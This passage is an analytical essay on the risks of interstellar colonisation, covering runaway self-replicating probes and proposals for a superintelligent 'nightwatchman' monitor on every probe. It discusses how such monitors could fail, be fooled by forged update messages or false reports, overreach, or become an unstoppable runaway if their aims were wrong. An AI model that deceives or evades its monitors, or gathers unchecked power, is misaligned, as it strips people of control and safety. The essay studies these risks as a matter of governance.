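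Torres combined this with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people need a powerful ruler to keep them from fighting. In Torres's view, no ruler could police colonies separated by such distances, so each would live in fear of the others and might attack first. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a discussion on a philosophy blog, quotes Torres's advice that, for colonisation, "the longer the delay, the better".

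The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018) replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that human aggression comes from natural selection, and that beings who no longer reproduce biologically would probably leave it behind. Minds that live in computers and can copy themselves easily have little reason to fight over territory. That may be true of those minds, but a fleet of replicators that passes on copying errors would again be subject to selection, which could favour machines that take material from others.

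Ćirković also objects to Torres's mention of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release. Stross's probes avoid this difficulty because they only need to destroy inhabited planets. Blowing apart 100 billion planets like Earth would take less than a ten-millionth of that energy, and the probes could draw it from the stars.

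Ćirković's case is stronger for ordinary warfare. A military expedition between stars would face long delays and enormous supply problems, while the defenders would know their own system and could concentrate their forces there. They could even destroy its resources before the invaders seized them. Plunder would not be worth the effort either, since billions of undefended stars would be available. But a replicator needs no supply line, because it builds its army from local material. A hostile fleet could also grow at those undefended stars.

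He accuses Torres of treating all colonisation alike. Messages cross the solar system in hours, and delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars would resemble those in ancient empires. The delays would have some of the effects Torres describes only at distances of thousands of light-years. If so, a cluster of nearby colonies might keep order among themselves, although colonies spread across a galaxy could not. A colony on Mars would be no more likely to lead to deadly conflict than changes that will happen on Earth anyway.

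Ćirković thinks Torres is really arguing against diversity, which would increase on Earth even if nobody left. Opponents on Earth could also reach one another far more easily. He argues that preventing diversity would take a repressive government, and he blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. Finally, he objects that if Torres were right about colonies and their weapons, an aggressive alien civilisation could easily destroy a humanity that stayed on Earth.

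Torres's argument depends on colonies being hostile fairly often, which Ćirković gives good reasons to doubt. Stone's argument requires only one colony to release a danger that the others cannot contain, so it would still apply in a galaxy where nearly all colonies were peaceful.

### Weak colonies, similar colonies or few colonies

Stone's first essay proposed banning interstellar travel until people had solved these problems, and looked to a government that could monitor every colony. The 2026 sequel sets out more options. Its title echoes Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which argues that there may be a level of technology at which a civilisation almost certainly meets disaster. Stone reasons that a galactic disaster is inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful, divergent and abundant, so removing any one of these properties would reduce the risk.

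Limiting power would mean finding the smallest amount of energy or material that could start a disaster and allowing no colony to own that much. An enforcer with greater resources would keep colonies below the limit. Stone acknowledges that the enforcer might become corrupt, change its values or cause a disaster itself, and that its control over borders and communications would restrict freedom. Colonies could instead agree to act together against anyone who exceeded the limit, but a few that rejected the limit could defeat its purpose by pooling their resources.

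A limit on resources would do little to stop replicators. Stone's proposal addresses dangers that need huge amounts of energy, and Stone assumes for this purpose that self-replicating spacecraft are not a threat. The seed in Freitas's 1980 design weighs 443 tonnes, so any colony with a modest space industry could build one. A limit low enough to prevent that would leave the colony with little industry. Ord suggests something close to this, with people living in comfortable low-technology societies or in virtual worlds from which they cannot affect the outside.

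Stone thinks keeping colonies alike is more promising. The founders could send the same AI systems to every star and update them from a central location as new dangers were discovered. Colonies might also agree without central control if advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions. They would need to agree only that nobody should risk destroying everyone else.

Running the same program in every system has its own dangers. The chance of disaster is then close to either zero or one, because a mistake that leads one colony to start a disaster would lead them all to start one. An attacker who captured the central location could corrupt every colony at once. Updates would also take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, and a colony whose machines had changed might reject them. OscarD, a reader of the first essay, worried about the loss of liberty and of different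 ways of living, though he thought safety might require some conformity.

The simplest option is to have few colonies, or none beyond the solar system. According to Ord's model, a small number could be safer than either one planet or millions, though nobody knows the best number. But with so few colonies, people would give up nearly everything they might have done with the rest of the galaxy. Stone agrees with Ćirković that this option would be worse if there were aliens, since a civilisation that stayed small would have little influence over what the aliens did.

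There may be time to decide. When Stone wrote the first essay, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the median date for a crewed interstellar mission at 2248, with a 25% chance of one by 2116. An early, slow mission might also be reversible, because faster ships could overtake it. Reversing it would be much harder if the first settlers had already released von Neumann probes.

Stone also considers a compromise in which people stay near home and send machines to collect energy and materials from other stars. There would then be no independent societies at those stars that could decide to attack. But the machines would have to reach billions of stars, and the most efficient way to do that is to let them replicate, so the risk that they replicate out of control would remain.

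## A monitor on every probe

Whether people settle other stars or only send machines to mine them, there must be a way to stop a colony that copies itself without limit. Its makers could do little from home, because the news would reach them late and their ships would arrive even later. Several writers have therefore suggested that every probe carry an AI monitor powerful enough to stop the colony locally.

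### Chasing a rogue probe

Suppose a colony ten light-years away launches an unauthorised probe, which flies directly away from us at a tenth of light speed. The news reaches us ten years later, when the probe is 11 light-years away, and we immediately send a pursuer at twice the probe's speed. The pursuer gains a tenth of a light-year each year, so it takes another 110 years to catch the probe. By then the probe has been travelling for 120 years and is 12 light-years beyond the colony.

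If the colony is D light-years away, the probe flies at speed v and the pursuer at speed u, both as fractions of light speed, the time in years from the probe's departure to its capture is

t = D × (1 + u) / (u − v)

For the same colony and the same probe, this gives:

| Pursuer's speed | Time until capture | Distance beyond the colony |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of light speed | 230 years | 23 light-years |
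| 20% | 120 years | 12 light-years |
| 50% | 38 years | 3.8 light-years |
| 99% | 22 years | 2.2 light-years |

The time is proportional to D, so if the colony were 1,000 light-years away, the pursuer at 20% of light speed would need 12,000 years.

These figures assume that the probe keeps flying, but a replicator would stop at the first suitable star. If that star were five light-years beyond the colony, the probe would arrive in year 50 and the pursuer in year 85. A probe that needed a thousand years to copy itself, like the one Freitas designed, would still be building its factory. One that built a copy every ten years would already have sent out three, perhaps in different directions, and a single pursuer could follow only one.

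Pursuit is much easier when the pursuer is many times faster. Stone thinks a later mission could probably catch up with the first interstellar settlers and invite them to join a common system of government, since the settlers would be in no hurry to move on. A ship flying at a tenth of light speed would need less than six years to overtake one that had left fifty years earlier at a hundredth of light speed. But this advantage shrinks as engines improve, because nothing can fly twice as fast as a probe travelling at more than half the speed of light.

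Pursuit between galaxies is hopeless. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, 2026), an essay from a research organisation concerned with very advanced AI, points out that colonies in neighbouring galaxies might not learn of a conquest for millions of years. They would also have little reason to act, since each would rather strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others.

### Governing by slow messages

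For most of history, a government's orders travelled no faster than a runner, a horse or a ship. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* gives the example of ancient Jerusalem, where the sighting of the new moon set the religious calendar. Couriers carried the news, and distant communities had to use approximate dates.

Sea empires dealt with the delay by giving power to their agents overseas. Chartered companies such as the Dutch and British East India Companies became almost sovereign there, and the British company eventually ruled much of India with its own army. This precedent is awkward for an AI monitor, because an agent with enough power to act without instructions can also use that power to pursue its own interests.

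Kevin Kohler, cited by Forethought, observes that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. Light travels a quarter of a light-year in three months. Neptune, about four light-hours away, is well within that distance, but the nearest star is 17 times as far. If Kohler is right, Ćirković was too optimistic when he compared the delays between neighbouring stars to those in ancient empires.

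But the three-month limit comes from societies of short-lived humans, and nobody knows how quickly control weakens beyond it. People who lived for thousands of years might tolerate a delay of decades. AI systems that thought much faster than people might find even a few months too long, because so much could change in a colony before a reply came.

The Space Review concludes that authority will have to move to the settlements. A habitat can't suspend life support while a legal dispute is settled on Earth, so it needs procedures, automatic systems and people that can act without permission. The same reasoning supports putting an AI monitor on each interstellar probe, since permission from Earth would take years to arrive.

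### The nightwatchman

The idea appears briefly in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Forethought, the supplement on space suggests that every probe sent to settle another star might carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from sending out probes to seize resources that belong to others.

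Forethought's essay, published in August 2026, turns this suggestion into a fuller proposal. The proposal's name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used "nightwatchman state" for a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against attack.

Forethought begins by granting that defenders might always beat attackers in space. Even then, one colony could harm all the others in three ways:

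- **Unlimited expansion:** it could race to claim every free star, and waste much of their energy on launching more and faster probes.
- **Galactic disasters:** it could trigger one of the catastrophes that Stone describes. Damon Binder, whom the essay cites, puts the chance that anyone could ever deliberately cause vacuum decay at about 25%.
- **Suffering:** it could create misery on an enormous scale, and its strong defences would keep anyone else from stopping it.

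Unlimited expansion is the danger closest to runaway replication. It would favour what the essay calls "locust" values, because the colonies that cared only about acquiring more would end up with the most.

To prevent all three, Forethought proposes these rules:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent monitor. Launches may have to wait until people have chosen its design and rules with care.
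2. At the destination, the monitor always remains strong enough to defeat anyone in the colony. It watches the growth of industry and the creation of new superintelligences, which must either share its aims or be unable to interfere with it.
3. The monitor lets no probe leave without a copy of itself, and blocks launches that break agreed limits on racing.
4. The monitor stops prohibited activities. For this, it or a trusted delegate must be able to check how the colony uses its computers and other resources.
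5. In everything else, the inhabitants govern themselves.

The monitor could also enforce agreements between distant colonies. Suppose someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to run their computers for a purpose the other values. If the partner in Andromeda cheats, the partner on Earth would keep the bargain for two million years before finding out. A monitor at each end could check the computers directly. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that monitors might collect taxes for projects that benefit the whole galaxy.

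Under the third rule, the number of monitors grows as fast as the number of colonies, so monitors could never fall behind the way human inspectors would. If the first probe carries a working monitor, and every working monitor releases only probes that carry another, then every colony has one. But if even one monitor failed, its colony could launch probes without monitors, and the colonies those probes founded would have none either.

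The harm from such a failure would depend on where it happened. Deep inside settled space, every star near a runaway fleet would already be occupied and defended, but a fleet at the edge could spread to empty stars. In a settled sphere 1,000 light-years in radius, only about 3% of the stars lie within ten light-years of the edge, so most failures would give a runaway little room to grow. Vacuum decay is an exception, because it would spread from wherever it started.

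Forethought wants monitors to be "100%" reliable, meaning that the expected number of failures across all colonies and all future time should be far below one. In the essay's scenario, there are billions of galaxies with millions of star systems in each, or at least 10^15 systems. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, each monitor's chance of ever failing would have to be one in 10^17. If copying a monitor failed once in a hundred million times, the limit that American guidelines set for engineered microbes, ten million colonies would start with a faulty monitor.

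The essay suggests backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is software mathematically proved to meet its specification. Like Ellery's defences for replicators, these protect the program better than the locally built hardware that runs it. The proof also doesn't show that the specification itself is correct.

### Probes that could leave without one

Forethought would exempt probes that travel very slowly or carry no self-replicating technology. The monitoring requirement would begin with the first probe that could win a race to the stars or was advanced enough to cause a galactic disaster. Nobody yet knows how capable such a probe would have to be. The essay warns against sending probes first and monitors later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower the monitors.

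It is easy to defend exempting a camera that flies past a star and builds nothing from carrying a monitor. A ship that carried settlers but no replicators would be riskier to exempt, since the settlers could design replicators after they arrived.

The exemption for slow probes is also doubtful. Tipler's slow probe, for example, would build fast ones when it arrived, but its own launch would be exempt. The launch would also be hard to notice, because it would take about a hundred-thousandth of the energy per kilogram needed to reach a tenth of light speed. It would make more sense to base the exemption on what a probe could build once it arrived.

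A slow probe gives its makers time to change their minds. After a thousand years, Tipler's probe would have covered only 0.3 light-years, and a ship flying at a tenth of light speed could catch it in about three more years. But someone would have to remember the probe and know where it was.

### Changing the rules

The monitors would accept new instructions from what Forethought calls "legitimate authorities". For example, if everyone voted for a new prohibition, every monitor would begin to enforce it. The monitors would also receive instructions on what to look for if a scientist discovered another way to destroy a galaxy.

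A vote takes much longer than a warning, which has to cross settled space only once. If the farthest colony is R light-years from the centre, the call for a vote takes R years to reach it, its ballots take R years to return, and the result takes another R years to go out. That comes to 300 years for settlements within 100 light-years of the centre, and 150,000 for a galaxy governed from its middle. Holding votes on fixed dates would save a third of the time, because no call would be needed. Eventually the expansion of the universe would carry some settlements out of reach of any message.

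Forethought leaves open who should vote and how. It expects few warnings about new dangers, because it would prefer to delay expansion until science is nearly complete. Such a delay would be sensible if possible, but nobody could be sure that science had nothing dangerous left to discover.

Updates would also make the monitors vulnerable to attack, because a colony that could forge an official message could order its monitor to permit a launch. The method for authenticating messages would have to resist forgery for as long as the monitors ran. Refusing all updates would remove this danger, but would make every mistake in the original rules permanent.

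Forethought accepts that its proposal might lock in bad rules. A long code that is hard to change could block moral progress, while a short one that is easy to change would leave gaps for rogue colonies to exploit. Forethought is glad that no past government could make its laws permanent, but argues that other plans would lock in far more, such as filling the universe with matter arranged to produce pleasure, or letting one wise AI make every important decision in each system.

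The comparison is fair, but it omits the option of delaying expansion, which would lock in less than any of these. Forethought itself favours some delay. But everyone would have to wait, since one early probe without a monitor could start an unmonitored fleet.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, describes a superintelligence that could enforce the delay. It would stay on Earth, keep the peace between countries, and stop any of them from launching probes to claim part of space too early. The essay compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gave other powers all of Canada in return for the rest of the galaxy. Nobody would respect that treaty now, because its signers could not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away.

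The same objection applies to a code written today for every future colony. The people writing it could not speak for those who would live under it, and would know little about their lives. The essay on the Earth-based system therefore includes a way to amend or retire that system with the agreement of the major powers of the day. The rules would not name any country, since the United States and China may no longer matter much in a century. Among colonies around different stars, even identifying the major powers could take thousands of years.

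### When monitors might switch off

Forethought suggests that the monitors could switch themselves off once people had settled every star they could reach, and ideally once the galaxies had drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to spread to the others. On some views of the universe's future, most lives would be lived after that, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. That fraction would be smaller still if civilisation lay dormant for billions of years first.

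The wait would last until our own group of galaxies loses contact with all others, in roughly 100 to 150 billion years, when the universe will be about ten times its present age. Marinko doubted that a probe could survive tens of thousands of years in flight, and the monitors would have to maintain and replace themselves for millions of times as long.

Gravity holds a galaxy's stars together, so neighbouring colonies would remain within reach of one another after the monitors had gone. A runaway could still threaten its own galaxy, though it could no longer cross to another. Forethought also concedes that switching off would do nothing to prevent suffering.

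The ability to switch off would need protection. A monitor would have to decide when to switch off based on observations and messages, and a colony might try to deceive it. Moving galaxies would be hard to fake if the monitor had its own telescopes, but reports that every reachable star had been settled would be easier to fake.

### One design or several

If all the monitors were identical, a single bug could affect every settled system at once. The monitors would be stronger than the colonies, so the colonies would have no defence. Forethought suggests using several very different designs that enforce the same rules, but adds that having more designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty.

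Suppose each monitor design has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw that its makers missed. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all the monitors are flawed. If ten independent designs are each used in a tenth of the colonies, the chance that all of them are flawed is one in 10^20, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6%.

Whether one monitor design or ten is safer depends on the danger. One unguarded colony could be enough to start vacuum decay, so ten designs are almost ten times as risky as one for that threat. If the flaw made monitors oppress the people they guarded, ten designs would be better, because a flaw in one would harm only a tenth of the colonies. For runaway replication, the safer choice depends partly on whether the flawed monitors are near the edge of settled space.

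Several independent designs could also share each colony and vote on every decision, so that a bug in one would not affect the result. If each of three designs had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single design used everywhere. The essay on the Earth-based system suggests a similar arrangement, in which one AI chooses an action, another checks that the rules allow it and a third carries it out. It also considers an American and a Chinese system that oversee each other, but doesn't settle what would happen if they disagreed.

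This depends on the designs being independent. If engineers trained the three AI systems on similar data, or relied on the same mistaken physics, all three might have the same blind spot, much as one mutation disabled both safeguards in the bacteria that Gallagher and colleagues engineered. The three would also have to remain about equally strong, or one could overrule the others by force.

### What the monitors would need to see

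A monitor has to detect attempts to build weapons, launch spacecraft or weaken the monitor's control. Forethought thinks the monitor might have to watch every large industrial site in a system, and acknowledges that some people would value such a future less because it gave up privacy or self-government. It compares the arrangement to the "freedom tags" that Bostrom imagined everyone on Earth wearing so that an authority could monitor them. Forethought hopes that only large-scale industry would need to be monitored this way.

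That hope seems reasonable for fast probes. Accelerating one tonne to a tenth of light speed takes at least as much energy as 100 million tonnes of TNT releases. Launching Freitas's 443-tonne seed at that speed would take about four months of humanity's present energy use, not counting waste or the fuel for braking. A monitor could detect preparations on that scale without listening to anyone's conversations.

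Smaller replicators would be much harder to watch. A one-gram seed would need the energy of only about 100 tonnes of TNT, which a small workshop could supply over time. How much privacy people kept would therefore depend on the size of the smallest machine that could start a colony, which nobody knows.

The ban on extreme suffering would require the most intrusive surveillance. Blocking launches requires watching factories and launch sites, but if minds can exist inside computers, a monitor would have to inspect the computations to know whether any of those minds were suffering. The *AI 2040* supplement suggests a monitor that only stops colonies from seizing what belongs to others, and it could do this without inspecting most computers. People worried mainly about runaway replication might reasonably prefer that version.

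Forethought proposes different levels of surveillance for different rules. For example, it might be acceptable for a few people to evade galactic taxes, but nobody could be allowed any chance of triggering vacuum decay. A monitor would sometimes make mistakes. The Space Review asks who could appeal when an automated system acts on late or corrupted data and harms someone. In a colony with a superintelligent monitor, the nearest authority that could overrule it might be many light-years away.

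### Keeping the monitor to its job

A fleet of monitors that copied itself to every star would also be a fleet of replicators. If its aims were wrong, it would be the worst possible runaway, because its makers would have designed it to be impossible to defeat.

Stone had already listed what a government would need in order to prevent galactic disasters:

- It must spread at least as fast as the settlers.
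- Nobody must be able to overthrow, manipulate or avoid it.
- It must know every possible route to disaster.
- It must be able to see any activity that might lead to one.
- It must have the power to stop that activity.
- It must be able to find emerging alien civilisations and work with them.

Stone remarked that the requirements for knowledge, sight and power "basically describe God". A monitor on every probe meets the requirement to keep up with the settlers, but its makers would have to trust it greatly if it also had that much knowledge, sight and power.

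Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, because a system built to find terrorists can also find political opponents. It says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the monitor would enforce only a narrow set of rules. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with exactly defined duties and prove them secure. AI systems in 2026 are a long way from this. Forethought says that perfect reliability is "not achievable today", and nobody can yet prove that even an ordinary AI model will follow its instructions.

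Even a monitor with a narrow set of rules might have to interfere widely. It must prevent anything that could end its advantage over the colony, which might include discoveries in physics, faster computers or a larger population. It could therefore hold back most of the colony's development while following its rules perfectly.

The night watchman in the essay on the Earth-based system would keep improving itself, so it could let other AI systems improve without losing its lead over them. But a proof about the original watchman would not automatically cover an improved version. The makers would have to prove that every later version kept the same limits, or accept a monitor that never improved and kept the colony from improving enough to overtake it.

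### Parrack's guardians

Forethought credits the idea to a long online comment that Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, wrote in reply to Stone's first essay. Parrack had long opposed strong government in space for fear of tyranny, but came to think that good defences were not enough, because competition would reward the colonies that cared most about expansion. If one of them did something horrific, he thought, its defences would keep everyone else out.

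Parrack imagined guardians called "servant angels" that could enforce the rules but had few privileges of their own. They might be intelligent beings whose safety anyone could verify, simple programs that enforced particular rules, or a mixture. They would escort settlers to a new star, help build the first factories and check that everything there followed the rules. Most people would live as digital minds in virtual worlds, where they could do almost anything. The rules would be strictest in the physical world, where someone could build a weapon or a probe.

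Parrack's account fills a gap in Forethought's, which requires the monitor to be stronger than the colony but doesn't explain how it would become so. A monitor that helped build the first factories would control the colony's industry from the start. Keeping that control would be harder once the colony had thousands of factories.

The two proposals also differ in how the monitors get their authority. Parrack would have people hand over power gradually, as they came to trust the system, and amend its definitions of catastrophe and tyranny as their cultures changed. That seems safer than giving the system full power at once, but it could work only close to home. A monitor sent to another star would need full authority on arrival, and the people who had sent it could not quickly revoke that authority.

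### An alarm without a police force

Jacob Watts, another reader of Stone's essay, proposed a much weaker system. Many separate machines would look only for signs of a few terrible weapons and immediately delete everything else they saw. They would have little power themselves. When they found something, they would alert others, who would decide what to do.

This would protect privacy better, and a faulty alarm could do far less harm than a faulty superintelligence. But the response could be too slow. If the alarm went to a neighbouring system ten light-years away, ships flying at a fifth of light speed would arrive 60 years after it sounded. Stone liked the idea but doubted that anyone could respond before a colony started vacuum decay, unless messages could travel almost instantly. Alerting the colony's own government would bring help sooner, but would be useless if that government had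 ordered the launch.

Watts accepted that enforcement might have to be powerful and local. In that case, he hoped for a system that could do nothing except stop superweapons, and he would watch the head of an automated research company much more closely than a poor farmer. Local police might install the system because neighbouring colonies would attack if they could not prove they had it. That threat works only if attackers can win. If defenders have the advantage, as Forethought supposes, a colony could safely refuse.

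The alarm would work much better inside the solar system, where a message arrives within hours and inspectors could wait near each colony. It could therefore be useful before anyone launches an interstellar probe.

### Growing in steps

A reader of Forethought's essay suggested making that period longer. This reader would increase people's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and then increase them tenfold again, whereas some proposals would give everyone an equal share of the reachable universe straight away. The reader counted about nine such steps before people were using all the Sun's energy, but there would be about thirteen, since humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts and the Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts. If each step took 20 years, all thirteen would take about 260 years.

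People would learn a great deal from watching replicators and monitors at each stage, while ships could still reach any colony within a few years. They could also test isolation by leaving a colony in the outer solar system without messages for, say, ten years, then visiting it to see whether its monitor had kept control.

Such tests would reveal common failures but not very rare ones. A failure rate of one in 100 billion would still mean about one failure in a fully settled galaxy, and ruling it out with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. No experiment in the solar system could run nearly that many trials, so people would have to rely on proof for most of their confidence. Without a proof, they could still mine the solar system and send out probes that do not replicate.
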